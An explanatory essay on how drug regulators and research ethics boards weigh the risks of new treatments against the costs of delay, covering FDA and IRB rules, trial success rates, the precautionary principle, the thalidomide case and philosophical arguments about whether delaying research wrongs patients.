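# Caution and delay in testing new medical treatments: how regulators and ethics boards weigh them

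## Who decides whether a new treatment may be tried in people

A clinical trial is an experiment in which people take a treatment so that researchers can find out whether it is safe and whether it works. In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until trials have provided that evidence, and it needs permission from both a regulator and an ethics board to start the trials. The regulator, a government agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), looks mainly at whether the trial is safe enough to begin. The ethics board, a committee of doctors, scientists and lay members, decides whether the study is acceptable for the people who take part. Americans call this committee an institutional review board (IRB), and most other countries call it a research ethics committee.

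Regulators and ethics boards can each be too lax or too strict. A dangerous treatment they approve for testing can injure or kill the first people who take it. Patients who need a good treatment go without it while it is delayed, and hardly anyone can identify them afterwards. Any argument about how cautious the system should be has to start with who decides what, because a faster regulator won't shorten a delay in a hospital's legal department.

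### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The sponsor is the company or institution that develops a treatment and takes responsibility for the trial. It starts with nonclinical tests, which are done in animals, cells or computer models rather than in people. Some explore whether the drug does anything useful, and others show which organs it damages and at what dose.

The sponsor then applies to the regulator. In the United States it files an investigational new drug application (IND). The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* requires the sponsor to submit a detailed protocol for each study, a description of how it makes the drug, any previous human experience with the drug, and the nonclinical results that led it to conclude that the trial would be reasonably safe. The sponsor must also identify the individuals who reached that conclusion. The first judgement that a drug is safe enough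 to test in people therefore comes from the organisation that wants it to succeed, and later reviewers assess the case that organisation has made.

Testing in people normally runs through three phases, which can overlap. Phase 1, which includes the first trial of the drug in people, usually involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers or patients. Investigators try increasing doses, track what the body does with the drug and watch for side effects. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred people with the disease, usually with a comparison group, and gives researchers their first substantial evidence of whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and produces most of the evidence on benefits and harms that doctors rely on.

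The sponsor then uses those results to apply to sell the drug, and at this point the regulator does weigh benefit against risk for all the patients who might use it. Approvals now tend to rest on fewer trials than they used to. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* reports that 69.4% of the products the FDA approved in 2024 rested on a single trial, whereas 59.1% of those approved in 2016 had three or more.

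Monitoring continues after approval, because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is only about a one in four chance that a phase 3 trial giving it to 3,000 people will include at least one case. Companies must keep reporting side effects once the drug is on sale, and the regulator can change the warnings on the label, demand new studies or take the drug off the market.

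This applies to drugs and to biological products such as antibodies, vaccines and gene therapies. Medical devices have a separate route, and a surgeon trying a new operation generally does not need a regulator's permission.

### What the regulator can stop

An investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency objects or gives the go-ahead sooner. If the FDA doesn't respond in that time, the sponsor may begin the study, provided an ethics board has approved it. Strictly speaking, the FDA has only declined to stop such a trial, although people often call it "FDA-approved".

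The FDA can stop a trial with a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends a running one. During a hold, no new patients may receive the drug, and patients already on it should come off it unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them. The agency can put a phase 1 trial on hold if participants would face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", if the investigators lack the right qualifications, if the investigator's brochure (the sponsor's summary, for the trial doctors, of what is known about the drug) is misleading or incomplete, or if the file contains too little information to assess the risks. It can also do so if the trial is for a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women only because they could have children.

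Faults missing from this list, such as poor manufacturing, can still justify a hold if they create that kind of risk, according to the FDA's own explanation of the rules, *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

A trial can go ahead if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, but once the agency imposes a hold, the trial needs its express permission. The sponsor must answer every objection, and the FDA then has 30 days to reply to a complete answer. If the FDA misses that deadline, the hold remains in place.

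### What the ethics board must find

The board has broader powers. Under the eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, it can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can later suspend a study that goes badly. Only minimal-risk research and minor changes can qualify for a quicker procedure. Otherwise, approval requires a majority of the members at a meeting that includes at least one person whose main concerns are outside science. The board must review each study again at least once a year. The hospital or university cannot overrule a refusal.

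Before approving anything, the board has to satisfy itself on a list of points in section 56.111 of the FDA's rules. Two of them matter most for a first-in-human trial:

- **Risks are minimised.** The study must use procedures that fit sound research design and do not expose people to risk unnecessarily.
- **Risks are reasonable.** They must be reasonable in relation to the benefits that participants can expect, if any, and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce.

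The rest concern fair selection of participants, informed consent and its documentation, safety monitoring and privacy, with added safeguards for people vulnerable to pressure. A parallel rule, section 46.111 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), covers research that a federal department conducts or funds. A trial can fall under both rules, but this seldom causes trouble because the FDA and its parent department originally adopted identical criteria.

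The words "if any" allow a board to approve a trial from which participants gain nothing. The value of the knowledge must then justify the risks on its own, as is normally the case for healthy volunteers in phase 1.

### The question that can fall between them

The FDA's review has a narrower aim. The agency tries to protect participants' safety and rights in every phase, but it assesses the scientific quality of the research only in phases 2 and 3. Its officials wrote that they thought it appropriate "to defer to sponsors" on the design of phase 1 studies. The agency does consider who the participants are, since a risk that is unreasonable for a healthy student may be tolerable for someone with weeks to live. But nobody at the FDA has to judge whether researchers will learn enough from a phase 1 trial to justify its risks.

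When a drug looks fairly harmless in animals but there is only weak evidence that it does any good, the FDA has no obvious ground for putting the trial on hold. The ethics board should still refuse the trial if the knowledge it is likely to produce does not justify even a modest risk. To decide that, the board has to judge how good the animal evidence is.

Many ethics boards are not fully confident that they can weigh the risks and benefits of early trials. For *Challenges of Conducting Risk-Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials*, Baugh, Bolcic-Jankovic and colleagues (2025) surveyed 148 people who chair or help chair ethics boards at US medical schools and research hospitals. Two-thirds found early trials harder to judge than later ones. When asked about analysing the risks to participants, 38% did not call their board "very prepared", and 42% did not when asked about analysing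 the value of the knowledge to be gained. Nearly three-quarters said their boards relied to a great extent on the investigator's brochure, which the sponsor supplies, while only 8% said the same of outside experts.

Most of the remaining chairs in the survey chose "mostly prepared", none called their board unprepared, and 91% thought it did a very good or excellent job. However, the chairs were rating their own boards, and the sample left out the commercial boards that companies can hire.

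More worryingly, 91% of the chairs took an IND as some assurance that a trial's risks and benefits were in balance. The FDA has not checked that balance, and according to Baugh and colleagues it rarely if ever blocks an early trial for weak supporting evidence. People also tend to assume that no company would start a trial without a good prospect of success, which *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs* lists as a common mistake. A weak proposal can therefore pass the sponsor, the FDA and the ethics board, with each assuming that another has weighed its risks and benefits.

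In the European Union, a sponsor files one application under a regulation that has applied since January 2022. One of the countries where the trial will run leads a joint scientific assessment, which explicitly weighs the expected benefits, including those to public health, against the risks to participants. Each country then examines matters such as consent and the suitability of the hospitals, involves an ethics committee under its own law, and issues a single decision. The European Medicines Agency's main role comes later, when it advises the European Commission on whether to allow a drug onto the market; it does not authorise trials. In the United Kingdom, the sponsor also makes one application, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency and a research ethics committee review in parallel. Both must approve the trial.

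### How many treatments succeed

About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 eventually wins approval. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled 60 estimates from 25 publications and found an average failure rate of 90.8% for the 2010s, close to the 89.7% of the 1960s. The rate was lowest in the 1980s, at 79.5%. The data stop in 2017, and some of the averaged studies overlap, so the decimal places mean little. Several of the researchers work for groups that oppose animal experiments or for firms that develop alternatives, which is a reason for care with their explanation of the failures. The counts, however, come from other people's publications.

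More recent figures look worse. The data company Citeline, in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), put the chance of approval at 6.7% for the years 2014 to 2023, down from 7.9% three years earlier. Its parent company, Norstella, in its own summary of the figures, gives the rate for each step, which makes it possible to follow 100 entrants through:

| Step | Share that gets through | Left from 100 |
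|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 47 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 13 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 7 |
| Application for approval | 92% | 6 to 7 |

Much of the gap between 10% and 6.7% may come from the unit of counting. Citeline counts pairs of a drug and a disease. If a company tests one drug against four cancers and wins approval for one of them, Citeline records three failures and a success, although the drug has reached patients. Multiplying the success rates of each phase also combines results from different groups of drugs, since the drugs in phase 3 in a given year entered phase 1 years before. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, list bias in this phase-to-phase method among the weaknesses of earlier work behind the usual 10% benchmark. One in ten is a fair round number for a drug's chance of approval, and one in fifteen for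 its chance in a particular disease. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that success rates across the industry in 2025 were the same as the year before.

A drug can fail without hurting anyone. Many fail because they do not work well enough, and Filipova and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to commercial, strategic and other non-biological reasons.

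### Where the time goes

Clinical development of a drug took about ten years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), and the regulator's 30-day review is a tiny part of that. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), from the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, describes the early steps. The department wrote it to argue for speed, so its choice of what to blame for delays deserves some caution, but its description of the process is useful.

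Much of the delay comes before sponsors apply to the FDA. They are often unsure what the agency wants and do extra work as a precaution. Some submit more than six months of data on how well the drug keeps in storage, when the FDA asks only for enough to cover the length of the trial. The FDA's review times don't include this delay, even though fear of the review causes it.

The regulator adds 30 days, or much more if it imposes a hold. Trials also lose time at the ethics board when a board waits for the IND to take effect before starting its review, or when a trial without federal money runs at dozens of hospitals and each hospital's board reviews the same protocol.

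Contracts and recruitment come next, and neither reviewer controls them. Hospitals and sponsors negotiate budgets and legal terms, sometimes for months, and then doctors have to find patients who meet the entry criteria. More time passes between trials while sponsors decide whether to continue.

The last possible delay is at final approval, when a drug has a 92% chance of reaching patients, according to Norstella, compared with under 7% when it enters phase 1. Patients therefore lose, on average, about fourteen times as much from a month's delay to one drug at final approval as from the same delay at the start of phase 1. But if a rule delays every drug by a month, patients lose about the same at either stage, because the same successful drugs arrive a month late, unless some sponsors give up because of the wait.

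## The argument for caution

Patients who would benefit from a drug lose out with every month that a regulator or an ethics board adds to its development. The usual defence of the delay is that an untested drug may do irreversible harm, and that officials should not need proof of the harm before they step in. Lawyers and philosophers call this reasoning the precautionary principle. It entered international law mainly through environmental treaties. The principle covers a range of rules, from some that are almost impossible to disagree with to others that, taken literally, would stop every trial of a new drug.

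### What the principle consists of

The Swedish philosopher Per Sandin breaks a precautionary rule into four parts: a threat, a state of knowledge about the threat, an action, and the strength of the command to take that action. Suppose a new drug might cause liver failure (the threat), and animal tests suggest this but don't prove it (the state of knowledge). The rule might then be that the regulator must (the command) delay the trial (the action). Many philosophers use only the first three parts, and Sandin added the fourth, as Steel notes in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. The fourth part matters in medicine because it determines whether a regulator is allowed to stop a trial or required to.

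Sandin (2004) also argues that a precaution is always against something in particular, and that people should say what. Delaying the trial guards against harm from the drug but does nothing about the disease.

Two wordings of the precautionary principle show how much its parts can vary. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992, and about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats both as standard examples.

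| Part | Rio Declaration | Wingspread Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| State of knowledge | Short of full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects still unproven |
| Action | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
| Command | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone | Measures "should be taken" |

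The Rio wording is a weak version of the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of proof is no reason to do nothing. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, a leading legal critique, Sunstein (2003) calls weak versions a truism, though a useful one because some people do demand certainty. In one poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure there was a problem.

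The strong version of the precautionary principle, which the Wingspread wording approaches, requires the developer to show that a product is safe before going ahead. Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, point out that nobody can prove a product will never do harm, since that would mean checking every future use of it. Defenders reply that they want evidence up to some threshold. A strong rule therefore settles who must produce the evidence, but regulators still have to decide how much is enough.

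The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is the closest thing to an official handbook on applying the principle. Officials must first identify a possible harm and have it scientifically evaluated, and the principle applies only if the size of the risk remains uncertain. Any measures they take must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and consistent with those taken in similar cases. They must compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and revisit the decision as evidence comes in. The Commission warns against aiming for zero risk but accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.

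The Commission goes further for drugs. It describes the requirement for approval before sale as one way of applying the principle, because the law treats a drug as hazardous until the company has shown otherwise. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to demonstrate the danger. Under the Commission's text, the law may not authorise a substance's use until its risk can be evaluated with enough certainty, "unless exceptionally for test purposes". Without that exception, no company could collect the human evidence that approval requires.

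### Two attempts to make it precise

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is a poor general rule. Suppose option A yields 7 or 6 depending on how things turn out, and option B yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, A is the right choice because 6 is better than 5. But if the first outcome has a 99% chance, B is worth 14.9 on average and A about 7.

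Gardiner therefore confines the rule to decisions that meet four conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any reliability.
2. The safe option guarantees a tolerable result, and the people deciding care little about doing better than that.
3. The other options could end in results they cannot accept.
4. Those bad results are realistic, and not merely conceivable.

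The argument is that sensible people already reason from the worst case when these conditions hold, as when they buy insurance (Gardiner's example), so a regulator whose decision meets the same conditions should take the precaution without waiting for the odds. The insurance example is a little awkward, because insurers have excellent statistics on fires and car crashes. But *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about odds that nobody can pin down from a policy of giving worse outcomes extra weight, which can apply even when the odds are known. Drug regulators may need both, since they know roughly how often new drugs fail but may know very little about a particular new molecule.

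Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any rule would favor a precaution that has negligible drawbacks and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so agreement among the rules there gives no guidance for cases with real trade-offs.

Steel's own version keeps the weak principle as a constraint on how officials decide, so they should not use any method that uncertainty can paralyse. Within that constraint, officials apply an adjustable rule that names a harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. Their choices for these three parts must pass two tests, which together make up Steel's idea of proportionality. *Consistency* requires that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it. *Efficiency* requires officials to choose the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

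The rule "if an activity might possibly cause irreversible harm, ban it" fails the consistency test whenever the ban might possibly cause irreversible harm too. Officials then have to require stronger evidence of harm, or choose a milder precaution, until the rule no longer forbids the precaution it requires.

Steel defends such a rule on historical grounds. Steel argues that regulators have systematically made serious errors by acting too late, as they did over asbestos, and that a pattern of errors of one type calls for a corrective. Steel also reviewed supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that most involved no regulation at all, or something mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on saccharin in the United States. On this account, regulators tend to act too late because the gains from a risky product are quick and go to influential parties, while the harms are uncertain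 or far off.

That history is a much less convincing argument for caution with new drugs, because most of it concerns products that people could sell until somebody proved them dangerous. Drug companies now have to show that a drug is safe before they can sell it. Critics of drug regulators, including some writing for the Hoover Institution, a US think tank, argue that officials have more to fear from approving a bad drug than from blocking a good one. This criticism doesn't undermine Steel's two tests, because they apply to any precaution, whichever way regulators tend to err.

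### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in October 1957. Pharmacies in West Germany sold it without a prescription, other companies took it to more than 40 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for sleeplessness and morning sickness. Companies promoted it as safer than barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills, because it was very hard to take a fatal overdose.

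In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide in the United States. Under a 1938 law, a company had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Kelsey and two colleagues thought the studies of long-term toxicity and the data on how the body absorbs the drug were insufficient. Many of the clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. In November Kelsey told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days, and she kept doing so as the company sent answers she found inadequate.

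In February 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage in their hands and feet after months on the drug. She asked the company seeking approval what it knew about the nerve damage, and in May she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had received no reports of harmed babies, but she knew from her wartime work on malaria drugs that some drugs pass from mother to fetus, and a drug that damaged adults' nerves might do worse to a developing child.

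In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, linked thalidomide to a wave of babies born with shortened or missing limbs, and Grünenthal took it off the market within days. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, published the same suspicion in December. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application to sell the drug in the United States in March 1962. Estimates of the number of children harmed worldwide start at about 10,000, and many of those children died in infancy. West Germany, which had the most cases, had no national regulator that reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, and neither did Britain.

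The United States counted 17 affected children. Some of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and others had received it from American doctors. While the company waited for permission to sell the drug, it distributed it as an experimental drug to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to about 20,000 patients. The company did not need the FDA's agreement to do this. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental, and many doctors kept no proper records.

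The Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Congress passed in October 1962, required companies to show with adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug works. They also ended automatic approval when the FDA did not object, so a company can sell a new drug only after the FDA approves it. Doctors running trials had to obtain participants' consent unless they thought it impracticable or against the patient's interests. The amendments also gave the FDA power over the trials themselves, which it used in 1963 to create the investigational new drug application (IND). A trial can still go ahead if the FDA does not object, so a sponsor faces a lighter burden to test a drug than to sell one.

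Kelsey's request fits Gardiner's conditions fairly well. Nobody could put a probability on harm to a fetus, the harm was realistic, and no parent would accept it for a night's sleep. The condition about caring little for further gains fits least well, because a sleeping pill that was hard to overdose on would probably have saved some lives. Her approach does better on Steel's efficiency test than a ban would have, because she asked a specific question that the company could have answered by doing more work.

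### What the case proves about proof

The existing requirement to prove safety kept thalidomide off the American market. A requirement to prove that the drug worked would not have stopped it as a sleeping pill, because it does help people sleep. That second requirement, the most famous part of the new law, came from a different argument. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun his hearings on the drug industry in 1959, with prices as a main concern. His bill was struggling until newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, and the thalidomide case then won it the votes to pass.

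There is still a good case for requiring evidence of both safety and benefit, as thalidomide's later history shows. The FDA approved the drug in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It was still just as dangerous to a fetus, but these patients had far more to gain than people with insomnia, and the FDA required strict controls, including pregnancy tests and contraception. A regulator who knew only how dangerous the drug was could not distinguish these uses from treating insomnia. A drug is considered safe when its risk is acceptable for its benefit, so a regulator needs evidence of the benefit as well.

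The case is weaker support for caution in general than its fame suggests. People remember it because the drug was a disaster, but a reviewer who delayed every application would also have been right about this one. The case doesn't show how many good drugs that habit would delay.

Kelsey's questions delayed the drug long enough for others to discover the birth defects in countries where pregnant women were taking it. If every regulator had simply waited, the drug's effects in pregnancy would still have been unknown in 1965. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall wants a precaution both to protect people from a threat and to produce evidence about it. Demanding studies of pregnancy does both, provided that the company carries them out.

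### When waiting can also kill

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle offers no guidance. It calls for regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation and inaction also create risks, so a regulator who applied the principle to every option would have to forbid them all. Sunstein argues that people miss this because they consider only some of the risks, noticing the losses a new product causes more readily than the benefits they lose without it.

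Harris and Holm make the same point with a medical case. The philosopher Walter Glannon had urged a pause before people develop treatments to extend life, and had warned against removing the sickle cell gene from the population because one copy of it protects against malaria. Harris and Holm reply that thousands of people will go on dying of sickle cell disease during such a pause, and that this harm, caused by caution, should make a cautious person hesitate.

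They add that the rule also blocks the research that could measure the danger. If a possible danger is enough to forbid the wide use of a technology, the same reasoning rules out large experiments, then small ones, then laboratory work.

Drug law raises the burden of proof as more people are exposed to a treatment. Each stage of testing has to justify only the next one, so the sponsor never has to prove at the start what only the full process can show. No drug regulator demands full proof of safety at every step, a rule that critics rightly say would make testing impossible.

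The clash between the dangers of acting and of waiting is harder to remove, and several replies to it fail for a fatal disease. One reply is to ignore any danger below a minimum level of evidence. That deals with far-fetched fears, but Steel points out that the contradiction returns once the harm done by the precaution passes the same threshold. In *A Paradox Out of Context*, Sandin (2006) replies to Harris and Holm that, in Steel's account, a precaution makes sense only relative to the danger at hand, so antibiotics before surgery are a precaution against infection, whatever their effect on bacterial resistance. Steel finds no justification for leaving out a plausible and serious harm. That must be right for a drug against a fatal disease, where the harm left out would be the disease.

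Others argue for caution on the grounds that doing harm is worse than failing to help. Steel answers that regulating is also an act, so any harm that follows from a regulation is harm the government does. The argument still has some force for a doctor who injects a volunteer with an untested substance, because the doctor would directly cause any injury. Whether a regulator wrongs dying patients by keeping a drug from them is a question about the duty to develop treatments.

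Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about the burden of proof, which requires companies to research the risks of their products. Read this way, the rule does not forbid everything. It sets a default and makes companies responsible for producing the evidence to change it. Drug law mostly works this way, usually without mentioning the principle. The Hoover Institution's essay, though hostile to the principle, notes that American regulation of medicines is precautionary even though American public policy does not use the term.

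Sachs's reading removes the logical contradiction, but patients still go without the drug while the company gathers its evidence. The delay hardly matters for a new sleeping pill, but if a disease kills most patients within two years, many of the people a long study was meant to protect could die before the first trial begins.

Steel's consistency test gives a better answer here. Suppose a drug for such a disease, which has no effective treatment, has damaged the hearts of some animals. If slight evidence of deaths is enough to stop the trial, then slight evidence that the drug would save lives is enough to rule out stopping it, so the rule forbids both running the trial and stopping it. A regulator can consistently refuse the trial only if the evidence that the drug will kill participants meets a standard that the evidence of lost benefit does not. Where the two are equally weak, the regulator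 has to find a milder precaution, such as starting with a very low dose, treating one patient at a time and monitoring everybody's heart. These measures make the trial safer and add little delay.

The defenders therefore make the principle coherent, but they do so by giving up the strong version's presumption against the new treatment in the cases where patients have most to lose by waiting. The test is still incomplete because it compares the quality of the evidence on each side but does not account for the number of people affected. For example, 20 participants might face the drug's dangers, while thousands of future patients might benefit from it. Weighing these groups' interests requires at least rough estimates of probabilities and a comparison of the harms from the two possible mistakes.

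The critics also overstate their case. Harris and Holm count the deaths during a pause against it, but only the deaths that the treatment would have prevented should count, and most treatments fail. Some precautions harm patients less than Harris and Holm feared. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a sickle cell treatment that edits a patient's own blood stem cells. The edit does not pass to the patient's children, so doctors can treat the disease without removing the gene from later generations, which Glannon worried about.

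Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle applies only when the safe option leads to a tolerable result, so it does not cover patients with an untreatable fatal disease, who have no such option. If a good treatment already exists, patients can wait in reasonable health while the sponsor does more tests, and the argument for requiring those tests is about as strong as it was for thalidomide.

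## The argument that delay is itself a wrong

Some philosophers and scientists take the case of dying patients further. If a treatment works, they argue, anyone who holds it up without a sound reason wrongs the people who die waiting for it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A treatment would save many people who will otherwise die.
2. If it arrives later than it could have, some people die who would have lived.
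3. Whoever delays it without good reason is responsible for those deaths.
4. So delaying it without good reason is a grave wrong, even if nobody can ever name the victims.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu has made this argument for years. Savulescu (2015), in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?*, imagines a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, so that each year's delay to a cure leads to 100,000 deaths. He thinks slow ethics review causes deaths in the same way, and has said elsewhere that whoever causes such a delay is responsible for the deaths.

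Savulescu was defending the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had just told bioethicists to "get out of the way". Pinker wrote in *The moral imperative for bioethics* that humanity lost 2.5 billion years of life to early death and disability in 2010, about a third of the potential total, and that a one-year delay to one effective treatment could mean death or disability for millions. He criticizes appeals to vague principles such as "dignity" and to fears about the distant future. Neither writer wants to abolish ethics review. Pinker accepts that individuals need protection from identifiable harm and thinks they already have it. Savulescu is less sure, because he thinks boards fuss over consent and miss real dangers.

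*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which the philosopher Max More developed as a rival to the precautionary principle, turns the argument into a rule that whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof and that officials must count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms. This burden of proof is poorly suited to first-in-human trials, because nobody can prove that a drug harms people before any person has taken it. The sponsor also holds nearly all the evidence, so a regulator who had to prove danger would have to allow almost every trial. The argument about delay depends only on the demand to count lost opportunities, which is much easier to accept.

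### What counts as a good reason

The third premise depends heavily on the words "without good reason". Savulescu (2013), in *Safety First?*, tests them with the example of two people lost in different parts of a desert. Emma has food and water, but Bill has neither and will soon die. Each finds an abandoned helicopter that they don't know how to fly. Emma would be foolish to try it, but for Bill even a tiny chance of escape is better than certain death. The risk of a fatal crash is therefore a good reason to keep Emma out of the helicopter, but not Bill.

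Savulescu has in mind people with motor neurone disease, a wasting disease of the nerves that control muscles. One patient he describes could expect to live two to five years, while developing a drug took eight to twelve. The helicopter comparison makes experimental drugs look slightly better than they are, since a toxic drug can take away months that a dying patient would have valued. Even so, the same risk can be acceptable for one patient and not for another, as it was with thalidomide.

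Other delays are plainly justified. Nature's *Bioethics accused of doing more harm than good* (2015) quotes the bioethicist and lawyer Daniel Sokol, who answered Pinker that misguided attempts to help have done "incalculable harm". One of Savulescu's own examples supports Sokol. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in 2001 after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Savulescu blames the researchers for not reviewing the earlier literature systematically, a check that he and two colleagues had urged on ethics boards about five years before. A board would have had an excellent reason to hold up the study until somebody did the review.

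### Whether people owe anything to research

The British philosopher John Harris, who with Holm criticised the precautionary principle, argues that everyone has a duty to support medical research and sometimes to take part in it. His first reason is that people who could prevent serious harm without an unreasonable burden on themselves, but don't, share responsibility for it. His second is that almost everyone in a rich country has benefited from vaccines and drugs that earlier volunteers helped to test, and it is unfair to free-ride by taking these benefits without contributing. Harris compares taking part in a trial to jury service, although he would make it compulsory only as a last resort.

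Brassington (2007), in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, thinks that these arguments fail and undermine each other, but does not deny that some duty to research might exist. On this view, patients are not free riding, because they already pay for medicine through taxes or insurance. Research is only one way to rescue people, and food aid or existing treatments may have a stronger claim because they help people who are suffering now. Rescued people also give their rescuers nothing in return, so anyone who accepts a duty to rescue must accept the free riding that the fairness argument condemns.

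Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, reply that someone who pays 50p towards a £10 ride still cheats the other passengers. Paying something isn't enough if the total falls short, and money alone may not produce enough volunteers. They also argue that beach-goers who have all paid for a lifeguard must still help a drowning swimmer if the lifeguard has wandered off. As for the supposed conflict, the swimmer need not repay the rescuer, only be ready to rescue someone else.

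That resolves the conflict, and the point about taxes looks right too. It is less clear why people should have a duty to take part in research in particular. *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* accepts that people should help others and repay past sacrifices, but argues that they may choose when, where and how. Philosophers call this an imperfect duty, and the standard example is giving to charity. Keeping a promise is a perfect duty, because the person who made it can't choose to keep a different one instead. On this view, someone who volunteers at a food bank every Saturday does nothing wrong by refusing to join a trial.

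Chan and Harris concede much of this. They never claimed that research takes priority over other ways of rescuing people, and they admit that nobody can say exactly how much support is enough. A later paper, *Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty*, bases the duty on a social contract instead of on rescue or free riding. It argues that people who did not know what care they would one day need would agree to take part in research, because good healthcare depends on it.

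The argument about delay holds even if the duty to help is imperfect, because freedom to choose how to help does not include freedom to stop others from helping. A regulator or ethics board that blocks a trial is stopping a sponsor who wants to run it and, usually, volunteers who want to join, so it needs a reason whether or not anyone had a duty to take part.

### Whether a delay is like a killing

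Chan and Harris hold that failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it directly. The best-known support for that view is a pair of cases from the American philosopher James Rachels. In one, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. In the other, a man with the same plan finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first.

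Those cases show that letting someone die can be as bad as killing when the motive and the ease of rescue are the same, but not that the two are always equal. If they were, a surgeon with five patients dying for want of organs would have a strong reason to kill one healthy visitor for the parts. Harris followed this reasoning further than most in a 1975 essay, which described a lottery that would choose healthy people to die so that their organs could save a larger number. He argued that the usual objections to it are weaker than they look. Most people would take the lottery as a reason to doubt that killing and letting die are always equal. Medical research already works on the view that they are not, since no country lets doctors inject an unwilling person with an experimental drug, however many lives the results might save.

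The third premise does not require full equality, though. A bystander who ignores a drowning child does something terrible even if murder is worse. A board that refuses a trial is closer to someone who holds the lifeguard back than to a bystander, and holding the lifeguard back is worse than standing idle because the child would otherwise have had help.

Comparing a delayed trial to holding back a rescuer leaves out that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works. Most new drugs fail, and some injure people. A short delay to assess those risks is reasonable, but a long delay over paperwork is not. How bad a delay is depends far more on its length and what the board learns from it than on whether refusing counts as an act or an omission.

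Another question is whether the board caused the delay at all. Dwyer (2015), a philosopher replying to Pinker, accepts the arithmetic in principle: if a drug could treat a disease that kills 250,000 people a year, delaying it by a year leads to 250,000 deaths. But she points out that Pinker names no case in which ethical scrutiny caused such deaths. ZMapp, an experimental drug for Ebola, reached few of the Africans dying of the disease because hardly any of it existed. Funders had neglected research on "exotic" infections.

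An ethics board's delay causes deaths only if the drug works, the trial is waiting on the board alone, and no other treatment arrives in the meantime to save the same patients. A month of review adds no delay if the hospital's lawyers need the same month for the contract. When these conditions hold, the board is a cause of the deaths, but so are a sponsor that submitted a muddled file and a funder that turned down the project two years earlier. A company that shelves a promising drug because the market is too small delays it indefinitely. If Savulescu is right about ethics boards, he should criticize companies and funders at least as strongly, and his premise, as he states it, covers them too.

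### Volunteers and future patients

An ethics board can picture the volunteers in a phase 1 trial, but not the patients who might take the drug in ten years. This tends to make the board more cautious.

The fact that volunteers are identifiable and patients are anonymous is a weaker reason to favor the volunteers than it feels. When the board meets, nobody has signed up, so the volunteers are anonymous too. By the time anything goes wrong they can be identified, but so can the people who die of the disease. Harris denies that joining a trial gives anybody a stronger moral claim than other people have. He sees two groups of vulnerable people with equal claims, rather than the usual picture of an individual against "society".

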